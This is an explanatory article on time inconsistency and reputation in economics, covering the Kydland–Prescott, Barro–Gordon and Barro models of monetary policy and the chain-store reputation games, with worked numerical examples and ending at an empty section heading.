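# The lack-of-commitment problem: time inconsistency and reputation in monetary policy, fiscal policy, selling and public office

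## Why a promise that cannot be made binding is not believed

The lack-of-commitment problem is the loss people or institutions suffer because others foresee that they will break a promise. For example, a central bank may promise low inflation, a government may promise not to seize what investors build, and a seller may promise good workmanship. Each gains when others believe the promise, and can gain again by breaking it after those people have acted on it. People who understand this withhold their trust, so everyone does worse than if the promise had been kept.

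A player has *commitment* when she can fix a future action now and cannot change it later. Under *discretion* she chooses each action when its time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse under discretion than under commitment, even when it knows the economy well and pursues a goal that everybody shares. Much of the economic literature on the problem builds on that article, which helped earn Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott the Nobel memorial prize in 2004.

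### A single sale

A game between one buyer and one seller, which Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, takes as a starting point, is small enough to solve in a few lines. The buyer moves first and decides whether to trust the seller, that is, whether to buy. If he does not, both get 0. If he does, the seller chooses her effort. Low effort gives her 1 and costs the buyer an amount c. High effort gives her 1 − θ, where θ is what the effort costs her, and gives the buyer a benefit b. With b = c = 1 and θ = 0.4 the payoffs are these:

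| Outcome | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, then high effort | 0.6 | 1 |
| Trust, then low effort | 1 | −1 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once the buyer has paid, the seller compares 1 with 0.6 and chooses low effort. The buyer can make the same comparison before he pays. He expects to lose 1, so he stays away, and both end with 0 although both would prefer the middle row. A promise of high effort does not help, because it does not change the seller's payoffs after the sale. Even a small temptation can prevent the sale. If high effort cost only 0.01, a seller who could not bind herself to it would still choose low effort after the sale. The buyer would still stay away, and she would forgo a profit of 0.99.

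Now suppose that she can commit, for instance through a contract that a court will enforce. If she promises high effort, the buyer buys, she gets 0.6 and he gets 1. She can do better still by promising less. Let her commit to high effort with probability p and low effort otherwise, in such a way that the buyer cannot know beforehand which he will get. His expected payoff is pb − (1 − p)c, which is zero or more as long as p is at least c/(b + c). Hers is 1 − pθ, which falls as p rises, so she wants the smallest p at which he still buys. With b = c = 1 that is one half, and it brings her 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Economists call this the Stackelberg payoff: what a player would get if she could commit to her best action before the others move. (Heinrich von Stackelberg studied markets in which one firm moves ahead of its rivals.)

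A buyer is willing to buy from a seller who has committed to high effort only half the time. He stands to gain 1 or lose 1 with equal chances, so on average he does as well as by staying away, and the usual convention is that he buys when he is indifferent. The result barely depends on this convention. If the seller commits to high effort 51 percent of the time, the buyer expects a gain of 0.02 and strictly prefers to buy, while her payoff falls only from 0.8 to 0.796.

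The Stackelberg payoff is the best outcome for the seller but a poor one for the buyer, whose gain falls from 1 to 0. Their combined payoff is 0.8, compared with 1.6 under a flat promise of high effort. A promise to randomize effort is also harder to police. At even odds the buyer expects some bad deliveries, so he cannot tell from a single one whether the seller has broken the promise.

### Fixed goals and changing tastes

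People also break promises to themselves, and economists describe this in similar terms. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who plans her spending over several years and later reconsiders. Suppose that in 1956 she gives a weight of 1 to pleasure this year, 0.6 to pleasure next year and 0.5 to pleasure the year after. Seen from 1956, a pleasure in 1958 counts for five sixths as much as the same pleasure in 1957. Once 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of only 0.6, so she wants to spend more at once than she had planned, although she has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm her earlier plan only if she discounts every future date at one constant rate. Otherwise she can plan around her own later disobedience, or she can bind herself in advance, as Odysseus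 did when he ordered his crew to tie him up. Shefrin (2025) describes such behaviour, including procrastination, as changing utility functions.

Unlike Strotz's consumer, the seller in the trust game ranks the outcomes the same way before and after the sale. At both times, she prefers low effort if the buyer is certain to trust her, since it gives her 1 rather than 0.6. Before the sale, however, her promise can influence whether he trusts her, and that influence is her only reason for wanting to keep it. Once he has bought, that reason is gone. *Time inconsistency* in this sense means that the best plan made today stops being the best choice once others have acted on it, although the planner's goals have not changed. The seller's problem arises only because she deals with someone else, whereas Strotz's consumer would have hers even if she were alone.

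Kydland and Prescott made the same distinction. They separated their case from earlier work by Robert Pollak, in which successive generations have different preferences, and wrote that the failure is "not due to myopia". Their policymaker takes the whole future into account. The failure arises because nothing makes a later policymaker consider how people's expectations of her policy affected their earlier decisions.

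They illustrated this with a flood plain. Suppose the government always wants what is best for its citizens. It is best if nobody builds on the plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If the government could commit to building no dams, the plain would stay empty. Without that commitment, people expect the dams and build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

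The problem therefore does not require a selfish seller. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes the surprising fact that bad outcomes can occur even when households are identical and the government cares only about their welfare, so that the government and the public want the same things. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), also stresses the absence of conflicting objectives.

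According to Stokey, two conditions are enough to create the problem. What people expect of future policy must affect what they do now, and what each person does must affect the others. The second condition creates the temptation. If everyone would be better off with more saving than each household chooses for itself, for example, a benevolent government has a motive to mislead households into saving more. Stokey concedes that the harmony of interests is somewhat illusory, because households that are alike still each look after themselves. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, found that the only conflict was that people value public goods but would rather not pay the taxes for them.

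### Four places where the problem arises

Pei names business, fiscal and monetary policy, and political economy as fields where the problem matters most, and cites four models. Barro's *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986) deals with inflation, and Phelan's *Public trust and government betrayal* (2006) deals with taxation and confiscation. In Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), firms are tempted to save on effort. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993 working paper, published in a journal in 1996) deals with corruption.

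| Who may betray | Who trusts, and how | Betrayal | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Wage setters, who expect low inflation and settle for moderate wages | Inflation higher than they expected | More output and jobs for a time; a lighter burden of public debt |
| Government | Investors, who produce or build | Confiscation in place of a moderate tax | The whole output instead of a share |
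| Seller | A buyer, who pays before he can judge the quality | Low effort | The cost of the effort |
| Official | A citizen, who hands over a sensitive task | A corrupt act | A private gain on top of the ordinary reward |

The rows differ in who gets the gain. A seller or a corrupt official keeps it. In Barro's model, the policymaker has the same tastes as the representative citizen, so the people surprised by the inflation also share the gain.

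They also differ in number. A buyer can bargain with a seller, but Phelan's households are so numerous that none of them can affect what the government sees or does, so each considers only whether confiscation is likely enough to make production not worthwhile. Dealings can continue even without trust. Tirole's suspicious principal still hires the agent, but for a less valuable task in which corruption does less harm.

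### Two meanings of reputation

Central banks, governments, firms and officials rarely play the game only once. Repetition gives a player a reason to keep her word, and the more she cares about later periods, the stronger that reason is. Her *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that she puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 0.6 in this and every later period is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Many authors multiply such a sum by 1 − δ to get an average per period, here 0.6, which they can compare with the payoffs of the *stage game*, the single interaction that the players repeat.

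Suppose the sale repeats with a new buyer each period and no known end, and buyers follow a *trigger strategy*: they trust the seller until the first instance of low effort and never again. A seller who always gives high effort earns a total of 0.6/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. One who gives low effort earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. High effort therefore earns at least as much if δ is at least 0.4, and at δ = 0.9 it earns six times as much.

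People would say that this seller has a reputation to lose. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in their survey *Reputations in Repeated Games*, call this the interpretive approach, because "reputation" is only a name for an equilibrium of rewards and punishments. Nobody learns anything about the seller, and after a hundred good deliveries the remaining game is identical to the one on the first day.

This kind of reputation has two weaknesses, both of which Barro acknowledged in earlier work with David Gordon. First, it is only one of several possible outcomes. If buyers never trust the seller and she would always give low effort, neither side has any reason to change, however patient she is, and the theory does not predict which pattern will prevail. Second, it requires that there be no known last period. If everyone knows which period is the last, the seller will betray the buyer in it, so the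 buyer will stay away. The seller then has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

In the second meaning, which Mailath and Samuelson call the adverse selection approach in their survey, buyers are unsure what type of seller they face. She may be a *commitment type*, who always takes the same action whatever the temptation, or an *opportunistic type*, who weighs the gain from betrayal against the later loss of trust. Her reputation is the probability buyers assign to her being the favourable type, given her record. Most models since Barro's use the word this way.

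Buyers revise such a reputation by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that, of 100 sellers who look alike, 20 are committed to high effort and 80 are opportunists who give high effort half the time. Sixty sellers then deliver high effort, 20 of them committed and 40 opportunists. A buyer who sees one good delivery should therefore raise the probability that the seller is committed from 1/5 to 20/60, or 1/3. In general, if μ is the reputation and p is the chance that an opportunist behaves well, good behaviour raises the reputation to μ/(μ + (1 − μ)p). A single instance of low effort reduces it to zero, because a committed seller never gives low effort.

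How much buyers learn from a good delivery depends on p, the probability that an opportunist behaves well. They learn nothing if opportunists always behave well, but if opportunists never do, one good delivery proves that the seller is not an opportunist. Under *imperfect monitoring*, buyers see only a noisy signal of effort, so a bad result lowers the seller's reputation without destroying it.

The opportunists in this example choose their effort at random, which is called a *mixed strategy*. This is rational only when the two actions are equally good for the chooser. Low effort saves the seller 0.4 today, so she is willing to randomise only if the resulting loss of trust lowers the present value of her future payoffs by exactly 0.4. With δ = 0.8, the value of her position next period must fall by 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the single sale, by contrast, she strictly preferred low effort,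 and only the binding promise held her to the odds of the promised lottery. Indifference constrains a player less than a binding promise does, because it gives her no positive reason to pick the probabilities that the equilibrium requires. Barro raised this difficulty about his own solution and answered only that she has no reason to pick any others.

Many of the later models also restrict how behaviour may depend on the past. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, the players respond to history only through a summary that is relevant to present and future payoffs, such as the current reputation. Buyers then treat a seller with a reputation of 1/3 the same way however she acquired it. This rules out the trigger strategy above, in which buyers punish a seller about whom they have learned nothing new. Phelan shows that if everyone knows the government is opportunistic, households in such an equilibrium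 produce nothing in every period, however patient the government is. Trust can survive in a Markov perfect equilibrium of his game only if the households are unsure which type of government they face.

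## Inflation under discretion and the threat of lost trust, 1977 to 1983

Before 1977, economists who wanted governments to follow fixed rules usually argued that governments know too little or give in to pressure too easily. Milton Friedman, the best known of them, proposed that the money supply should grow at a constant rate. He argued that monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays, so attempts to steady the economy can unsettle it, and that a rule would help the central bank resist political pressure. But as Fischer (1988) points out in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, a policymaker with discretion can follow any rule that would steady the economy and remain free to depart from it when something unforeseen happens. Discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule.

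Economists also had a mathematical method for using discretion well, optimal control theory. At each date the planner takes the current state of the economy as given and picks the best action, assuming that she will choose later actions in the same way. Kydland and Prescott set out to show that this method still works when people have *rational expectations*, meaning that they forecast as well as they can from what they know, including what they know about the government. They noticed that the method did not produce the best available policies, but at first they thought this a minor problem. After further thought, prompted largely by criticism from the economist Christopher Sims, they rejected the method for economic planning altogether.

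### Planning one step at a time

Optimal control suits a system whose present state depends only on past and current decisions. A rocket does not change course today because its pilot will turn tomorrow, but a firm may cancel a factory today because it expects a tax tomorrow. Kydland and Prescott made the difference precise with two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ with an eye to the g₂ they expect. By the time period 2 arrives, x₁ is in the past, so a government with discretion picks the g₂ at which

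∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0.

A government that commits to g₂ in advance also counts its influence on x₁. It adds a further term to the left-hand side before setting the total to zero:

(∂x₁/∂g₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the change in people's earlier behaviour multiplied by what that change is worth to society. Discretion gives the best result only if the term is zero, either because expected policy does not affect what people do beforehand or because that effect does not change welfare.

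In the flood-plain example, the extra term represents the houses that people would not build if they knew no dams would follow. A law against building on the plain would also solve the problem. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, society gains most if every firm may copy it, so a government that decided afresh each time would refuse to protect the inventor. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. Few economists would recommend this policy. Instead, they ask how long patents should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the harm that monopoly does to consumers. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to compare rules for monetary and fiscal policy in the same way.

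Kydland and Prescott also simulated what happens when a government repeatedly uses control theory to set a tax credit for investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government computes the best credit from those estimates, firms adapt to the new policy, and the economists have to estimate again. In one simulated economy, performance improved for two rounds and deteriorated after the third. The policy the process settled on was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was about as large as if the variables the government cared about had been 10 percent off target on average. In another economy, the fluctuations grew with every round. The process usually settled down, but in each such case they found a simple rule that performed better. Because the economies were invented, the exercise shows that this can happen, but not how often it has happened to real governments.

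Kydland and Prescott proposed that Congress legislate simple monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. The reason to deny policymakers discretion, they wrote, is "not that they are stupid or evil" but that even a wise and honest policymaker who does what is best in the current situation gets a worse result than one bound by a rule.

### Ten percent inflation that nobody wants

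Kydland and Prescott's most influential example concerns inflation and unemployment. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned this into a model that takes only a few lines to solve. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. The cost to society in each period is

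z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where a and b are positive numbers. The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation.

Under discretion, the policymaker acts after people have formed their expectations, so she treats πᵉ as fixed. A small rise in inflation adds aπ per point to the cost and b per point to the benefit. She therefore raises inflation until aπ = b, which gives π = b/a. People can work this out, so they expect b/a from the start. Surprise inflation is then zero, and society bears a cost of (a/2)(b/a)² = b²/(2a).

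If the policymaker can bind herself, people expect whatever she has committed to. The surprise term then drops out, the best choice is zero inflation, and the cost is zero. She could do better still by breaking such a promise if people believed it. With πᵉ = 0 she would choose b/a and bring the cost down to −b²/2a, a net gain. Measuring inflation in percentage points and setting a = 1 and b = 10 gives these figures:

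| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise that people believe | 0% | 10% | −50 |
| Binding rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Discretion | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Zero inflation that nobody expected | 10% | 0% | 100 |

The last row, which follows from the same formula, shows why a well-meaning policymaker cannot solve the problem by keeping inflation at zero for one period. If wages already allow for 10 percent inflation and there is none, labour becomes expensive and unemployment rises, which harms society more than the inflation would have.

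In this version she chooses 10 percent whatever people expect, because every point of surprise is worth the same to her. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a common variant in which unemployment matters more the further it is above her target. Suppose that unemployment is 6 percent when there is no surprise, her target is 4 percent, and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also that she gives the square of inflation a tenth of the weight she gives the square of the gap between unemployment and her target. If people expect no inflation, she chooses about 2.9 percent. If they expect 2.9 percent, she chooses 4.9, and if they expect 4.9, she chooses 6.4. She chooses the rate people expect only when they expect 10 percent, and unemployment is then still 6 percent. A policymaker who gave inflation half that weight would end up with 20 percent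 inflation and the same unemployment.

### Why surprise inflation tempts a benevolent policymaker

Barro and Gordon trace the temptation to create surprise inflation to other policies that have already distorted the economy. Income taxes and unemployment benefits, for example, lead people to work less than would be best for society. Part of what someone produces in an extra hour goes to the government in tax and benefits others, but she ignores that part when deciding whether to work. Surprise inflation leads everyone to work a little more by mistake, and each person gains only from the mistakes of others. Without such distortions the temptation would disappear, and a promise of zero inflation would be credible without enforcement.

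Government debt provides another motive for inflation. Inflation that lenders did not foresee reduces the real value of what the government owes them without discouraging anyone from working or saving, because the lending has already happened. Barro and Gordon put the United States public debt in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, or $7 billion counting only privately held debt, which they considered more accurate. In the same year the government earned about $8 billion from creating money.

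The benefit b should therefore be larger in wars and recessions, when taxes are especially harmful, and when the public debt is large. Inflation should then be higher too, although it would surprise the public no more than before. Barro and Gordon thought this could explain why inflation and the normal rate of unemployment had risen together in the United States over the previous 10 to 15 years.

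The weaker part of their cost function is the harm from inflation. Barro and Gordon admit that economists cannot explain very convincingly why steady inflation is so harmful, and a low value of a implies very high inflation. Fischer reports a different complaint from Friedman, who suspected that central bankers really care about avoiding accountability and gaining prestige. If he was right, a and b do not measure what drives policy, but the time inconsistency would remain for any policymaker who gains from surprises, whatever her motives.

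### One period of lost trust

A binding rule is one remedy. Barro and Gordon explored another in the same article, a trigger strategy with a short punishment. They supposed that people expect the inflation the policymaker has announced as long as last period's inflation matched what people had expected. If it did not, people expect the discretionary rate b/a for one period and then trust her again.

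This punishment is rational for everybody. During the period of distrust, people expect inflation of b/a. A policymaker who takes that expectation as given does best by choosing b/a, so the forecast is correct and trust therefore returns in the following period.

Suppose she has announced a constant inflation rate π. Keeping to it costs (a/2)π² in each period. If she cheats, she chooses b/a, and the cost this period falls to bπ − b²/2a. The difference between the two is what Barro and Gordon call the *temptation*:

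temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)².

In the next period she pays b²/2a instead of (a/2)π². Discounted to the present, this loss is the *enforcement*. With the discount factor δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the discount rate per period,

enforcement = δ(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²].

She keeps her word if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. At zero inflation it is not. With a = 1, b = 10 and r = 10 percent, cheating on a promise of zero inflation gains 50 now and costs 50/1.1, or about 45, later. People know this and do not believe the promise. A promise of slightly higher inflation is more credible, because the gain from cheating falls quickly while the later loss hardly changes. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = δ(b/a + π), so the lowest inflation rate that the threat can sustain is

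π = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) = (b/a) × r/(2 + r).

With b/a = 10 percent and r = 10 percent, this is 10 × 0.1/2.1, or about 0.5 percent. The loss to society is about 0.11 per period, compared with 50 under discretion. In this example, the threat of a single period of distrust reduces the loss almost as much as a binding rule would.

The result depends on how long a period is. Barro and Gordon define a period as the time for which the policymaker can benefit from cheating. If wage agreements last three years and she discounts at 10 percent a year, r is 33 percent and the lowest sustainable inflation is 1.4 percent. Doubts about whether she will still be in charge also raise the lowest sustainable rate. If the relationship has a one-in-five chance of ending in each period, δ falls from 0.91 to 0.73, and the rate rises from 0.5 to 1.6 percent. The rate rises further during a war, when the present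 matters far more than usual.

### Saving trust for emergencies

A rule can prescribe different inflation rates in different periods. Suppose b is 14 in emergencies and 6 in quiet times, both are equally likely, and people must form their expectations before they know which it will be. With a = 1, the best binding rule is 4 percent inflation in emergencies and 4 percent deflation in quiet times. People expect zero inflation, the average of the two rates. The policymaker gains 48 in an emergency and loses 32 in a quiet period, for an average gain of 8.

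In quiet times, deflation looks pointless to the policymaker because it causes a recession she could avoid. But if she never deflated, people would expect higher inflation, and inflation would help her less in emergencies. Barro and Gordon describe deflating in quiet times as an investment in credibility, made when it does little harm and used when it is most valuable. As with constant zero inflation, the threat of one period of distrust is not quite enough to enforce the ideal version of this rule, but it can enforce a version with more inflation.

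In this example, a rigid rule of zero inflation in every period produces no loss, while discretion produces an average loss of 42, so the rigid rule is much better. Discretion would be better if the variance of b exceeded the square of its mean. Fischer reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of shock. A rigid rule removes the inflationary bias, but it also prevents the central bank from responding to events that nobody could write into the rule.

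Rules of this kind require that people can later tell whether an emergency was real. Matthew Canzoneri studied the case in which they cannot, because only the central bank knows the forecast it used to set the money supply. People then have to judge the bank by inflation alone, and they withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some threshold. The bank has no reason to cheat, but bad luck sometimes pushes inflation over the threshold, and expected inflation is then high for a while even though the bank kept to its policy. Stokey argues that a central bank can reduce this problem by choosing a policy that is easier to observe. People can see at once whether it has kept a promised exchange rate, but they can only infer its money-growth policy from noisy data. A fixed exchange rate may therefore be preferable even if it allows somewhat larger swings in inflation.

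### Too many equilibria

The most thorough criticism of these results is Kenneth Rogoff's *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (1986). Rogoff accepts that concern for reputation probably restrains central banks, but argues that economists had not shown it to be an adequate substitute for legal constraints.

His main objection is that the model allows too many outcomes. With the numbers above, one period of distrust can sustain any constant inflation rate from 0.5 to 10 percent. The length of the punishment is also arbitrary. If distrust lasted two periods, the loss from cheating on a promise of zero inflation would be about 87 instead of 45. That exceeds the gain of 50, so zero inflation would be sustainable. Barro and Gordon noted that longer punishments always look better in their basic model, since nobody has to carry them out, and that they had no satisfactory way to decide which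 length would prevail.

Rogoff adds that punishments can be harsher. Suppose that after a betrayal people expect 12 percent inflation for one period, and will trust the central bank again only if it delivers 12 percent. It will do so, because choosing 10 percent would reduce the loss by only 2 now and prolong the distrust. The loss from a period at 12 percent is 72, or 65 when discounted, so this threat can also sustain zero inflation. Rogoff does not find such behaviour plausible, but uses it to show how little the theory rules out.

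People can produce any of these outcomes without conspiring against the central bank, because each person only wants to forecast inflation correctly. If everyone else expects 10 percent after a betrayal, anybody who expects something different will be wrong. But this does not explain how millions of people come to agree on what counts as a betrayal and how long distrust should last. In Rogoff's view, the models replace a problem of cooperation with one of coordination. Fischer likewise finds it hard to see how the public could select a punishment unless it acted as a single trade union. Barro notes that if the private sector could act as one, it is unclear why it would still suffer from the distortions that make surprise inflation attractive.

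Barro and Gordon's answer was to let the policymaker choose by announcing an inflation rate at the start. People judge her against that rate, so she announces the best one that is credible. Rogoff was "extremely uncomfortable" with this kind of reasoning, because governments have obvious motives for making false announcements and the public has little reason to listen to them. An announcement would be more credible if breaking it had other consequences, for example if abandoning a fixed exchange rate also ended a tariff agreement. But that would be a partial commitment, and the policymaker would no longer be relying on reputation alone.

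Rogoff also found it implausible that expectations in Barro and Gordon's model react as strongly to a tenth of a percentage point of unexpected inflation as to a massive increase. If small surprises caused only small changes in expectations, many of the equilibria might disappear. He thought this a promising way to reduce their number, but warned that it might eliminate the good equilibria as well as the bad ones.

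Rogoff shows that the objection that trust unravels from a known last period is much weaker if the policymaker cares even slightly about what happens after she leaves. Suppose she gives the first period after her departure a weight of one hundredth, and people would extend any distrust of her to her successor. In the example above, that is enough to hold inflation in her last period to about 9 percent instead of 10. The prospect of losing this small advantage holds inflation to 5.8 percent in the period before, then 2.3, 0.7 and 0.5 percent going further back. A long-serving policymaker would therefore keep inflation low until near the end of her term. Rogoff also doubts that many policymakers have a fixed horizon, since the public's experience with one central banker is likely to affect what it expects of the next.

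Defenders of reputation can cite central banks that had discretion and still kept inflation low. Fischer observed in 1988 that those of Germany, Japan and Switzerland had done so, and that Britain and the United States had deliberately lowered prices after several wars to return to their old gold parities. But the officials may have kept inflation low because they disliked it more than most people do, rather than because they feared losing trust. Stokey, looking back after 25 years, considered it easy to show that a sufficiently patient policymaker can be trustworthy without a binding rule. That is correct, but it shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Rogoff had asked why people would settle on it. He called the resulting doubt about what others will expect strategic uncertainty, and counted it as a possible drawback of leaving monetary policy with few constraints.

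Barro and Gordon knew that they could instead model people as unsure of the policymaker's type. They did not do so because they had "nothing interesting to say" about why policymakers' preferences would differ. Barro used this approach three years later, assuming that policymakers differ in their ability to commit.

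## Barro's policymaker of unknown type, 1986

Barro took his approach from two articles about price wars published in the same issue of a journal in 1982. Both dealt with the game theorist Reinhard Selten's puzzle of why a chain store would ever fight its rivals.

### The chain store that might enjoy a fight

Suppose a chain store has a monopoly in each of several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens one, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing, but one would expect it to fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones.

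Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the chain's payoffs and the number of towns. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would not fight there. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same argument applies back to the first town, so every rival enters. A seller's promise fails in the same way when everyone knows the last period. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this conclusion is odd, because a rival who had watched the chain fight in every town so far would still expect it to share the market with him.

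Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added the assumption that rivals see a small chance that the chain is of a type that gains from price wars and always fights. An ordinary chain that shares the market even once reveals its type, and every later rival then enters. It therefore fights early rivals to make later ones take it for the fighting type.

In their example, a rival who enters gains 1/2 if the chain shares and loses 1/2 if it fights. He stays out if the probability that the chain is the fighting type exceeds (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including his own. Suppose this probability starts at 1/10. Rivals stay out as long as four or more towns remain, because 1/16 is less than 1/10. The rival with three towns left enters, and an ordinary chain then fights him with probability 1/3. If the chain fights, rivals raise their estimate of the probability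 that it is the fighting type from 1/10 to 1/4.

Even if the rivals start with a doubt of only one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten towns remain. Adding towns does not increase the number of rivals who enter, so in a long game this small doubt keeps them out of almost every town.

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same result with a chain that is certain to lose money in a price war. The chain's rivals allow for a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Selten's argument requires *common knowledge*, which means every rival must know that the chain prefers to share, know that the other rivals know it, and so on without end. A slight doubt at any level can break the argument. As the doubt in Milgrom and Roberts's model shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the fear of them still keeps rivals out.

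### From price wars to inflation

Backus and Driffill applied Kreps and Wilson's analysis to inflation in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985). A government tempted to inflate corresponds to the ordinary chain, and keeping inflation at zero corresponds to fighting. They also used the model to explain why attempts to bring inflation down may cause recessions. Driffill later summarised the main result in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, writing that uncertainty about the government can give it a reason to keep inflation at zero for most of the game without any formal commitment. In Backus and Driffill's companion article, *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), the private sector also plays strategically, and each side learns about the other.

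Barro kept the mechanism but changed how the public forms its expectations. In *Inflation and Reputation*, people expect either zero inflation or the full discretionary rate, and they choose between the two at random. Barro objected that a figure chosen this way is not really expected inflation. Someone who sees a 45 percent chance of 10 percent inflation, and otherwise none, should expect 4.5 percent. In his model, as in his work with Gordon, each person makes the best possible forecast.

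Barro's policymakers also differ in their ability to commit rather than in their tastes. He notes that Milgrom and Roberts had suggested this kind of uncertainty and that Guido Tabellini had already applied it to central banks. He thinks this assumption makes little difference to the results, but it means both types want what the public wants.

### Cheating now or one period later

Barro uses the same cost function as in his work with Gordon, with a = 1 and b = 10, so discretion produces 10 percent inflation and a cost of 50 per period. The policymaker serves from period 0 to a publicly known final period T. A committed policymaker always delivers zero inflation, while an opportunistic one minimises the present value of costs. Any inflation reveals that she is opportunistic, so when she first inflates she chooses b/a, the best rate for her once she no longer hides her type. People then expect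 b/a for the rest of her term, and she delivers it.

Let α be her reputation, the probability that she is committed, and p the probability that an opportunist imitates the committed type in a given period. Inflation is positive only if she is opportunistic and does not imitate, so people expect

πᵉ = (b/a)(1 − α)(1 − p).

If inflation is zero, the policymaker's reputation rises to α/(α + (1 − α)p), just as a seller's does after a good delivery.

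An opportunist randomises only if cheating now and cheating next period are equally good for her. After the next period she will have revealed her type in either case, so she needs to compare only two periods. Cheating now reduces this period's cost by b²/2a, or 50, whatever people expect. If she has already cheated, next period costs her b²/2a, again 50. If she has waited, she can cheat then, at a cost of −b²/2a + bπᵉ, where πᵉ is the inflation people expect next period. The two options are equal when

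b²/2a = (b²/a − bπᵉ)/(1 + r).

Solving for expected inflation gives

πᵉ = ((1 − r)/2)(b/a).

With r = 0.1, this is 4.5 percent. The loss from cheating next period would then be −50 + 45 = −5 instead of 50. Waiting therefore reduces next period's loss by 55, which is worth exactly 50 now.

If people expected inflation above 4.5 percent next period, the opportunist would gain too little from surprising them then, so she would cheat at once. If they expected less, she would wait. This threshold does not depend on her reputation, so expected inflation must stay at 4.5 percent while she randomises, however good her record becomes. As her reputation improves, the probability that an opportunist imitates the committed type must fall just enough to keep expected inflation unchanged.

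This also determines how fast reputation grows. If people expect 4.5 percent and the only possible outcomes are 0 and 10, the probability of zero inflation is 0.55, or (1 + r)/2 in general. By Bayes' rule, each period of zero inflation therefore divides reputation by 0.55. In the last period an opportunist no longer benefits from reputation and certainly cheats, so only a committed policymaker delivers zero inflation. Reputation at the start of that period must therefore be 0.55. One period earlier it must be 0.55², or about 0.30, and the period before that 0.55³, or about 0.166.

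### Eleven periods in office

Suppose that the last period is period 10 and that 16.6 percent of potential policymakers are committed, which is 0.55³. As long as inflation has been zero in every earlier period, the figures are these:

| Period | Reputation at the start | Chance that an opportunist imitates | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.166 | 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.46 | 4.5% |
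| 9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 4.5% |

The opportunist is certain to imitate through period 7. People know this, so they expect no inflation and learn nothing from seeing none, and her reputation stays at its starting level. If she cheated in period 0, she would gain 50 at once and then lose 50 in each of the ten remaining periods, a loss with a present value of about 307. She first becomes indifferent in period 7, because the starting reputation in this example is exactly a power of 0.55. If it were slightly higher, she would strictly prefer to wait in that period too.

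An opportunist begins randomising in period 8. At the start of the term, the opportunist has a 54 percent chance of first cheating in period 8, a 30 percent chance in period 9 and a 16 percent chance in period 10.

A longer term lengthens only the phase of certain imitation. With 20 more periods, that phase would last through period 27, and the last three periods would be unchanged. A lower starting reputation lengthens the uncertain phase, but slowly. If only about a quarter of one percent (0.55¹⁰) of potential policymakers were committed, an opportunist in a long enough term would still imitate for certain until the last ten periods. If more than 55 percent were committed, she would imitate for certain until the last period.

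The threat is stronger than the single period of distrust in Barro's work with Gordon, because people do not forget that a policymaker has proved to be an opportunist. In an endless term, cheating on zero inflation would gain 50 once and cost 50 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 500 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Reputation then enforces zero inflation, which one period of distrust narrowly failed to do. It fails only if the discount rate is 100 percent or more, which means the policymaker gives next period at most half the weight of this one.

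### Forecasts that look too pessimistic

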